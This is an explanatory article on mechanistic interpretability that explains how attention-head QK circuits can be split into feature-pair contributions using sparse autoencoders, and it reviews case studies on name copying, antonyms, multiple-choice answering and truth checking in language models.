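# Why QK circuits are hard to explain: which features make an attention head look where it does

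## What is a QK circuit, and what would it mean to explain one?

A QK circuit is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words the network draws on while it processes the current one. It is named for the query and the key, the two vectors it compares. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and they rely on attention, an operation that moves information from one place in a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, can often trace what information attention moves. It is harder to explain why the information came from that place and not another. That depends largely on the QK circuit.

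### Inside an attention head

A language model works on tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones, and its basic task is to predict the next token. For each token position, the transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

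A layer consists of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, and an attention half, which moves information between positions. The attention half has several attention heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. In a typical language model, a head can look only at the current position and earlier ones.

Write $x_q$ for the residual stream at the position that is looking, and $x_k$ for the stream at a position it may look at. The head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn these long vectors into much shorter ones of length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. From them come a query $W_Q x_q$, a key $W_K x_k$ and a value $W_V x_k$. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, scaled down:

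$$s(q,k) = \frac{x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The head computes one such score for every position it can see. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{q,k} = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,j)}}$$

For example, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the attention pattern for that query. They always sum to 1, so one position's weight can increase only if others decrease. Finally, the head takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O \sum_k A_{q,k} W_V x_k$, to the residual stream at the query position.

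Real models usually rescale the residual stream before a head reads it (normalisation), and many use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to the tokens' positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that, with rotary embeddings, position can affect a score without being present in the residual stream.

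### Where to look and what to copy

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the score, and only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This matrix describes the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise matter only through their product, $W_O W_V$. This is the OV (output and value) circuit, which determines what the head copies from the attended position and where in the residual stream the head writes it.

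Elhage and colleagues argued that the two circuits can be studied separately, because once the attention weight on a source token is fixed, the effect on the output depends only on that token. This separation also causes recognisable mistakes in the one-layer models they studied. A head that attends back to "keep" might raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at", but it must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit relates "keep" only to "in" or "at", and the OV circuit relates "keep" only to "mind" or "bay", so no part of the head relates all three words.

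$W_{QK}$ has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$. This means it can be written as a sum of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ terms, each pairing one direction on the query side with one on the key side. The score is also bilinear, which means that with the key side fixed, the contributions from different parts of the query side add, and vice versa. Most attempts to explain a QK circuit start from this bilinearity.

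In a one-layer model without MLPs, the residual stream contains little besides the token's embedding, so one can expand the QK circuit into a table with a row for each token the head might attend from and a column for each token it might attend to. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues could search it for large values, but they acknowledged that nobody could understand all of it at once.

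From the second layer on, a table of tokens is not enough to explain a QK circuit, because earlier heads have already written into the residual streams that the query and key read. The standard example is the induction head. If a text contains the sequence A B and A later appears again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. It can do this only because an earlier head has written "the previous token was A" into the stream at B. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, summarizes the QK circuit of such a head in a single rule: if the query token is X, look for a key preceded by X. This is about as good as an explanation of a QK circuit could get. Stating such rules for other heads requires a vocabulary for what the residual stream contains.

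### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name" or "the previous token was A". Features are used instead of individual neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that neurons can come to respond to mixed concepts even without a shortage of dimensions.

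To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder multiplies them by the dictionary $D$ to get back an approximation $Dz$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

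where the first term penalises errors of reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. The average number of features active at once is the L0 of the autoencoder, and a lower L0 means a sparser explanation. A person or another model then gives each feature a label by looking at the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues advise treating the result as one valid approximation among several, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Any account of attention that uses these features inherits that uncertainty.

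An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a network of sparse features trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, where the layer is usually an MLP. Each feature therefore has both a condition that activates it and an effect on the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. These transcoders read and write within a single token position, and only attention heads move information between positions.

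*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt. It studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on another, and the input to a feature is exactly the sum of the edges leading into it. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. For an individual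 graph, the researchers add the transcoder's error back in, which restores the original output on that prompt.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Edges add up only if the calculation is linear, and attention is not linear. The residual stream enters the attention score twice, once through the query and once through the key, and the scores then pass through a softmax. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem with a method that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. They run the model on the prompt, record every head's attention pattern, and then treat the recorded weights as constants. With the patterns frozen, the graph still captures the information that flows between positions through the OV circuits, but it leaves out the QK circuits.

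How much this matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model correctly chose B. The attribution graph traced that answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which in effect explains only that the model answered B because there was a B to copy. The graph did not show how the model had singled out 1945, because it did that by choosing where to attend. The graph for a prompt in which the model had to repeat the name of an "Aunt Sally" also left out how the model chose where to attend. The researchers wrote that in many such cases the limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". They had also picked their published case studies from prompts where attention was not central, so the method's successes are weak evidence about prompts where it is.

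Freezing attention patterns remained common practice after *Circuit Tracing* appeared in March 2025. More than a year later, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still detached them from its graphs of language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) did the same for an image generator, calling the decomposition of attention weights into features "a separate, harder problem". In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues had already published a way to bring attention scores into the graphs. Barez and colleagues cite that work in their 2026 survey, but still list extending cross-layer transcoders to attention patterns as an open question.

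Plotting an attention pattern shows where a head looks but not why. A plot can show that a head put most of its weight on "1945", but it doesn't show whether the cause was that the token is a date, that it is the right answer, or that it stands in a list. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) nonetheless describes the QK circuit as "already legible" because anyone can plot the pattern and look at it, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half of the head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining the QK circuit to the dot product, which reduces everything the two tokens have to do with each other to a single number.

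Explaining a QK circuit means explaining the attention weights themselves, whatever the model then does with them. This is also a different question from whether attention weights explain a model's output, which two papers disputed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could give equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that their conclusion depended on one's definition of explanation.

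### Three things an explanation might be

The most modest aim is to explain one query-key pair on one prompt by identifying which features on either side led this head, at this position, to give that token a high score. This kind of explanation is comparatively easy to check. The features' contributions should add up to the score, and steering, which means turning a feature up or down inside the model to see what changes, should shift the attention in the expected direction. But the explanation doesn't directly show how the head works in general. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, writing in 2025 on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, described the same limit in attribution graphs. They called the graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

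A description of a head over all text would have to state what the head looks for in general, well enough to predict its attention on prompts nobody has examined. But a head may not look for any single thing. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role on the prompt under study, and say they do not expect those heads to play only that role elsewhere. A head that performs several unrelated jobs is called polysemantic, and a description that fits one of its jobs perfectly can be wrong about most of its behaviour.

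Both of these aims are about explaining a head, and the head may be the wrong unit to explain. Ameisen and colleagues warned that examining QK circuits head by head could mislead if an interesting behaviour is spread over several heads, each with its own QK circuit. Their warning is based on the attention superposition hypothesis, which holds that the real building blocks of an attention layer are single-purpose attention units, also called attentional features, and that one unit may be spread over several heads that also serve other units. An explanation would then have to divide the whole layer into these units, each with its own rule for where to look and what to copy. Nobody can assume that a layer divides so neatly, and a good account of one score, or even of one head, would not show that it does. The following sections cover single scores, then heads, then whole layers.

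## How can an attention score be split into pairs of features?

An attention score is bilinear in the residual streams at the query and key positions. Splitting each stream into features therefore splits the score into a sum of contributions, most of which come from one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. The sum is exact, but how well it explains the score depends on the dictionary that supplies the features.

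### Multiplying out the score

Start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream that the head reads. Write $d_i$ for its feature directions and $z_i$ for their strengths at a given position. Autoencoders usually also add a constant vector, the bias $b$, which is the same for every token. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce is the error $\varepsilon$. With the error included, the two residual streams are exactly

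$$x_q = \sum_i z^q_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j z^k_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Write $M$ for $W_{QK}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, so that the attention score is $x_q^\top M x_k$. Replacing both vectors with their parts and multiplying out gives

$$s(q,k) = \underbrace{\sum_{i,j} z^q_i z^k_j \, d_i^\top M d_j}_{\text{feature with feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_i z^q_i \, d_i^\top M b + \sum_j z^k_j \, b^\top M d_j}_{\text{feature with bias}} + \underbrace{b^\top M b}_{\text{bias with bias}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_q^\top M x_k + (x_q - \varepsilon_q)^\top M \varepsilon_k}_{\text{terms containing error}}$$

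A feature-with-feature term is the product of the query feature's strength, the key feature's strength, and their interaction $d_i^\top M d_j$. The strengths change from prompt to prompt, but the interaction does not, because it depends only on the weights of the head and the autoencoder. When both features are active, a positive interaction raises the score and a negative one lowers it.

The feature-with-bias terms come in two forms. A key feature paired with the query-side bias raises a token's attention score whatever the query token is. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount at every key position, at least without normalisation or rotary embeddings. The bias-with-bias term does the same, and shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the softmax output. The last group contains every product with an error on either side, and these terms have no interpretation.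 Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size and label each feature, so a reader can start with the largest terms.

In a small example, two features are active at the query position, Q1 with strength 2 and Q2 with strength 1. Two are active at the key position, K1 with strength 3 and K2 with strength 1. Q1 and K1 interact at 0.5, Q2 and K2 at 1.0, and Q1 and K2 at 0, as do Q2 and K1. The query-side bias also interacts with K2, at 0.5. All other terms are zero.

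| Query side | Key side | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | K1 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Q2 | K2 | 1 × 1 × 1.0 | 1 |
| Bias | K2 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **4.5** |

The largest contribution, 3, requires both Q1 and K1. Removing either one lowers the score from 4.5 to 1.5, so adding the effects of the two removals would count the same 3 points twice. If neither query feature were active, the score would still be 0.5, because the bias term depends only on K2.

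Normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, which depends on all the features at once. The usual solution is to treat the divisor as a constant. Kamath and colleagues pass each feature direction through a linearised version of the normalisation layer before computing the interactions, and fold any constant that the layer adds into the bias. Attribution graphs also treat the divisor as a constant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt and describes the resulting model as linear only around that input. The contributions still add up to the score the model computed, but they are less reliable for predicting what would happen without a feature, because removing a large feature also changes the divisor and therefore every other contribution.

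### From Othello-GPT to GPT-2

He, Ge and colleagues (2024) made early use of this decomposition in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a transformer with 1.2 million parameters to predict legal moves in Othello. One head in its second layer attends to the opponent's moves, and the researchers split its score for a black move attending to the white move before it. The largest contributions came from pairs in which the query side indicated a black move and the key side a white one. Some of these components were learned features and others were position embeddings, which identify the player because the two sides usually alternate. Position embeddings could appear among the components because this model adds a position vector to the residual stream, unlike models with rotary embeddings.

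In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. They first traced an output back through the OV circuits and transcoders with the attention patterns fixed. Then they picked out the attention links that mattered, split the scores of those links into feature pairs, and traced the features in the top pairs back the same way.

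In one of their examples, the text contains "WebM" twice, and the model has to predict "M" after the second "Web". An induction head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest contributions to that score paired a "Web" feature at the query with a "previous token was Web" feature at the key. This matches the standard account of induction heads, even though the autoencoder that learned the features wasn't told what to look for. The "previous token was Web" feature came mainly through a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and that head's scores depended on features that collect information from the position embeddings. Ge and colleagues also found a head that attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. They attributed this mainly to a bias interacting with the bracket features, so it is a real example of the third row in the table above.

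Both studies trained their dictionaries on what each attention layer and MLP adds to the residual stream. He and colleagues argued against training a separate dictionary on the stream at each layer, because the features before and after a layer would then belong to different dictionaries, and subtracting one description from the other would not show what the layer had added. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless chose dictionaries of the residual stream in 2025, because they also wanted to know which heads were worth explaining.

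### Which heads carried an edge

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so somebody has to decide which scores to split. According to Kamath and colleagues, the closest earlier work took its heads from a previous analysis done by hand. They instead compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to a given edge of an attribution graph. For a source feature $u$ at the key position and a target feature $v$ at the query position one layer later, the loading of head $h$ is

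$$z_u z_v \left( d_v^\top W_O^h W_V^h d_u \right) A^h_{q,k}$$

The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction, and $A^h_{q,k}$ is the attention weight. A high loading requires both to be large. If both features have strength 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.01 has a loading of 0.009, while a head with an attention weight of 0.4 and an OV factor of 0.5 has a loading of 0.2. Someone who looked only at attention plots would choose to explain the first head, which contributes little to this edge.

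The formula assumes that the information passed through a single head, but in a graph built from transcoders, an edge can connect features many layers apart. At each layer in between, the information can go through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options per layer, so there are 169 routes across two layers and about 138 billion across ten, before counting the different tokens it could stop at. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

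Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Every edge then spans one layer and can't pass through a chain of heads, although several heads in the same layer may still share it. They experimented with three versions:

- multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with sparse features that move information between positions
- autoencoders on the output of every attention layer, used alongside transcoders for the MLPs
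- autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer

The researchers chose the residual stream because reconstruction errors in the other two versions accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. With this choice, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the researchers estimate them from gradients and warn that the results may be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt. The new graphs therefore explain more about attention but lose the linear MLP edges that were part of the appeal of transcoders.

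This approach is practical only if a few heads account for most of an edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports such a case, though in a model trained further to make its attention sparse, where one would expect fewer links to matter than in an ordinary model. On a prompt where the model gives "small" as the opposite of "large", five key-query pairs in late layers accounted for 80% of the attribution on the edges from the "large" features to the output "small". The features driving the keys were related to "opposite" and "large", which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues had found for a similar prompt.

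### Reading interactions from the weights alone

Since the interaction $d_i^\top M d_j$ doesn't depend on the prompt, one can compute it for every pair of features without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) did this for three open-weight models, including Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their Gemma dictionary has 16,384 features per layer, so each head has a table of about 268 million interactions. Elhage and colleagues made a similar table for one-layer models using tokens, but using features instead makes the table usable in deeper layers.

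To find features that matter for attention, Liu and Deng simulated attention across the whole dictionary. They used each feature in turn as the query and all the features as keys, then applied a softmax to the interactions to get attention weights. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention went to just ten key features. They called a feature a key hub if it received, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten query features that attended to it most. About 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists and 6% were key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B.

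They then tested samples of query specialists and key hubs in the running models. On a text that strongly activated the sampled feature, they removed it and measured the change in the next layer's attention. For comparison, they removed an unflagged feature of similar size that was active on the same token. Removing the query specialist changed the head's attention pattern more in 93 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, and the change was typically about 100 times as large. For key hubs the range was 88 to 98%. This is good evidence that the weights reveal which features influence attention. It is weaker evidence about particular pairs, because for query specialists they measured only how much the pattern changed, not whether the predicted key features lost attention.

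The table also leaves out much of what determines a real score, including the feature strengths, the bias terms and the distance between tokens. Two features may interact strongly but never occur in the same text. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their simulated competition is much stricter than a real one, in which perhaps a few hundred features are active. They also normalise each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the sum of the features. They checked this by comparing the results with and without normalisation across 128 heads. The rankings were similar, with average correlations of roughly 0.88 to 0.99, but the comparison did not include the normalisation that the model applies to real text.

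The difference between Gemma and Llama may come partly from their autoencoders. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, and a larger dictionary may split one direction into several features. If two features each carry half of a direction, each gets half of the interaction, and both may fall below a threshold that a single undivided feature would have passed.

### How much depends on the dictionary

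The terms in a QK attribution add up to the attention score for any dictionary, even one made of random directions, because the error is defined as whatever the features leave out. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. The share of the score that comes from terms that don't include the error is more informative.

That share can be lower than you would expect from the autoencoder's quality, because the score multiplies two imperfect reconstructions. Suppose an autoencoder gets the direction of both vectors right but makes each of them 10% too short. The terms without error then yield only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the score. Such shrinkage is common because the training penalty on feature strengths encourages it, and Ge and colleagues had to adjust their autoencoders after training to correct it. The share can also be low for a particular head even when the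 average error is low, because the head reads only a small share of the residual stream's directions and the error may be concentrated in those.

Errors can also stop an investigation partway. For the multiple-choice question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not trace far how the model had computed it because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Ge and colleagues remove the errors from their graphs before interpreting them, although they note that the errors help the model perform. Lee and colleagues, who find the relevant directions without an autoencoder, plot the unexplained part of each score beside the explained parts. They also point out that when two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which set one subtracts first.

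Even a small error would not show that the features correspond to anything the head uses. Testing that requires a case where researchers already have a good idea of what the head uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses indirect object identification, one of the best-studied tasks in the field. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified "name mover" heads that attend to the right name and copy it.

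Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three properties: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They built a supervised dictionary by averaging. For example, the feature for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. They computed these features directly from the query and key vectors of each head, so an attention score splits into plain dot products between features.

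For one name mover head in layer 10, nearly all of these products were close to zero, except for three pairs that each matched a property with itself. Two of them fitted the earlier account, in which the head uses the repeated name and the order of the names to avoid the wrong one. The third was unexpected, because the query also contained the correct name, and this lowered the head's attention to that name. The head therefore suppressed both names and distinguished them only by their order. When the researchers computed the dictionary in other ways, the pattern was less sparse and harder to interpret.

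Sparse autoencoders did worse than the supervised dictionary. Swapping one supervised feature for another was generally enough to change a name or the order in the model's internal representation. Autoencoders trained on prompts from the task needed more changes and worked less well. Those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a statistically significant effect. The web-text autoencoders did about as well as a control autoencoder with random feature directions, though the control had the advantage of being trained on the task's own prompts.

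Two of the failures occurred in the queries of the same layer-10 head. The autoencoders learned many features for the correct name but few for the repeated name, even though both affected the output by a similar amount. The features for the correct name were slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated name. The autoencoders also split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning. A QK attribution based on such a dictionary would poorly capture two of the three interactions that matter in this head. The interaction involving the repeated name would have no feature of its own and would end up in the error or under other labels. The interaction involving the order could appear as a different pair of features on each group of prompts.

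Makelov and colleagues studied a single task in a small model and did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so newer ones may well do better. They also concede that a dictionary could be useful even if its features don't match the properties a person would choose. They could build supervised features for comparison only because earlier work had established what this circuit does. For most heads nobody has such features, so nobody can check in this way the autoencoder that supplies the labels in a QK attribution.

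## What have feature pairs shown about real prompts?

Researchers can test a QK attribution without a trusted dictionary to compare it against, by changing a feature that supposedly drives a head's attention and checking whether the head then attends elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on a few short prompts, including the two that the earlier attribution graphs had failed to explain.

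### Repeating a name

One prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In the standard account of induction, an early head marks "Sally" as following "Aunt", and an induction head at the second "Aunt" then looks for that mark.

Kamath and colleagues started with the second step and found that a small set of heads carried the "Sally" information to the end of the prompt. The feature pairs showed that these heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. These criteria are looser than the exact-match rule for induction heads in Anthropic's research notes. If the text had mentioned both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob, neither criterion would have distinguished the two names, so the model would have needed other feature pairs or positional information to choose between them.

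In *HeadVis* (2026), a study built around a tool for browsing attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues found that other induction heads in Haiku also match loosely. Heads in early layers often look for literal repeats, while some in the middle layers match "aunt" with "uncle", or a word with its translation. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The feature pair that contributes most is a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only its QK circuit is loose.

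To test the "Aunt Sally" account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in the heads with the highest loadings, but only where those heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still have copied "Sally", because the vectors they copy from had not changed. After the change, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the features matter on this prompt, and it suggests that attending to names in general was not enough to sustain the copying.

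For the first step, in which a head looks one token back, the feature pairs matched "first name" features on "Sally" with features for titles that come before names, which activate on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." One would also expect such a head to rely on position, but the researchers left positional information out of this analysis, and they expect it may matter. If a text contains several names with titles, each name should attend to the nearest title. A list of feature pairs could look convincing here even if the head's attention depended heavily on distance.

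### When other heads compensate

To end the repetition, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, even though the mechanism had seemed to involve only a small set. They suspect that other heads compensate, so that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

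They call this the "hydra head" effect, after a phenomenon described in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In that study, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute substantially more to the output, which partly made up for the loss. Most other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLPs that normally counteracted the removed layer's contribution did so less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure the compensation. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up about 0.3. Measuring only the drop in the score would put the head's direct contribution at less than half its actual size.

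Freezing attention patterns prevents only the compensation that works through a change in attention. Heads that were already attending to "Sally" can still copy it, which may be why the researchers still had to steer several heads. Later MLPs can also respond. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different account of such cases, in which the apparent repair comes from opposition that already exists in the undamaged model. On the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that fitted this account were counterweights, meaning they push against the components under study. Removing those components leaves the counterweights with less to oppose. The freezing experiment can't distinguish this from a backup head that switches on, because freezing would block either change if it happened through attention.

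Negative results are hard to interpret because other heads can compensate for the one being steered. A head's feature pairs may have mattered even if steering it changes nothing. Steering a tenth of the heads together may change the answer, but that wouldn't show what any one of them contributed.

### Opposites in French

Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("large"). The earlier attribution graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but it didn't show why "small" turned into "large". The researchers guessed that some heads reverse the meaning of what they copy.

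The blog post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* provides independent evidence that such heads exist. It examines OV circuits in models of various sizes and architectures and identifies heads that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". A head like this would make unhelpful predictions if it acted on every adjective in the context, so its QK circuit has to depend on whether the prompt calls for an opposite.

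In Haiku, a limited group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Their scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and more likely to answer "petit" itself or a word close to it in meaning, such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

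The wrong answers were still about smallness, so the model was still using the word "small" but not the instruction to reverse it, perhaps because other heads still carried "small" to the end of the prompt. The researchers concluded that at least two mechanisms contribute to the answer, so the "opposite" features explain only part of it.

### Choosing the right option

Kamath and colleagues began with a hypothesis about how Haiku answers "B" to the question about the end of World War II. They proposed that the model first copies the letter "B" onto the date 1945, where a "correct answer" feature is also active. Heads at the end of the prompt look for that feature and copy the "B", which later heads can use to find the letter itself.

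The feature pairs supported one part of the explanation, that these heads look for the correct answer. "Correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query token is. The same key features also interacted with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened this tendency.

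The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, which changed the model's answer. They steered everything from the start of one option's text to the start of the next option's text, including the date, the line break and the next option's letter. The experiment therefore shows that the features matter somewhere in that stretch, but not which token they have to be on.

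The researchers could trace the "correct answer" features back only one step before error nodes prevented them from going further. The features seemed to combine information at the date itself, that the war ended in 1945, with "end of World War II" features in the question. The study therefore explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines which option to mark.

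In later preliminary work, Anthropic researchers tested the mechanism on a larger set of prompts. They gave Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The statement therefore seems to have disrupted the model's choice more than it made the model reliably pick the wrong option.

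In 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the correct option. The usual feature pair still increased their attention to it, but another pair reduced it. This second pair combined a query feature for refusing a harmful request and offering an alternative with key features for harmful content. In a typical answer-selection head, their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when done only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

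The key-side results were less consistent. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answers, but increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Parts of the residual stream that the dictionary did not capture also interacted with the refusal feature, in ways the researchers could not explain. Still, the results on 129 questions are better evidence than the one question about the war that these feature pairs affect multiple-choice answers.

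The feature pairs don't show that models always answer multiple-choice questions this way. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, another blog post, points out that a model can't mark an option as correct while reading it if the question comes afterwards. Nor can it mark the first option while reading it in "Which of these hands would win in rock-paper-scissors?", because whether the first hand wins depends on the second. Yet models can often answer correctly when the options come first. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 98.6% on a set of easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In three combinations of Llama model and question type, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both formats.

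This is a good reason not to treat "correct answer" features as the general mechanism, but it doesn't contradict the steering results, because Kamath and colleagues studied a different model and put the question first. The post also acknowledges that the same heads could work in more than one way. With the options first, those heads might use other feature pairs to compare the content of the question with the content of each option. Luger and colleagues later studied this head in Haiku and found that it responds to many kinds of relevant content, not just correct answers. Splitting the Llama heads' scores into feature pairs in both formats would directly test whether those heads compare content when the options come first.

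### Checking whether a statement is true

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence that it does.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both received strong input from the word "banana", and many of the features supplying that input were generic ones for nouns. Those features did not explain why the same word supported opposite answers.

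The explanation was that different heads had carried the information. The researchers called the ones that responded to a match concordance heads and the ones that responded to a mismatch discordance heads. They found the same heads at work when they asked whether 18+5=23, which Haiku accepts, and whether 18+6=23, which it rejects. The feature pairs affected the two groups in opposite ways:

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
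|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red | Banana | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Numbers 5 apart | 5 | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Numbers 5 apart | 6 | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

In the banana prompts, concordance heads and discordance heads both attend from the colour word back to "banana". The OV circuit of a concordance head then adds information that the property is plausible, while that of a discordance head adds information that the statement is wrong. The answer therefore depends on which head attends to "banana". The earlier attribution graphs could not show this because they summed the contributions of all heads into a single edge.

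To test this on the prompt about a yellow banana, Kamath and colleagues turned one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This happened even at moderate steering strengths. Because the intervention targeted the heads' queries and did not replace the word in the prompt, it is good evidence that the comparison in these heads can determine the answer. Scaling up the output of one such head could also reverse the answer, but this doesn't show how much the head normally contributes.

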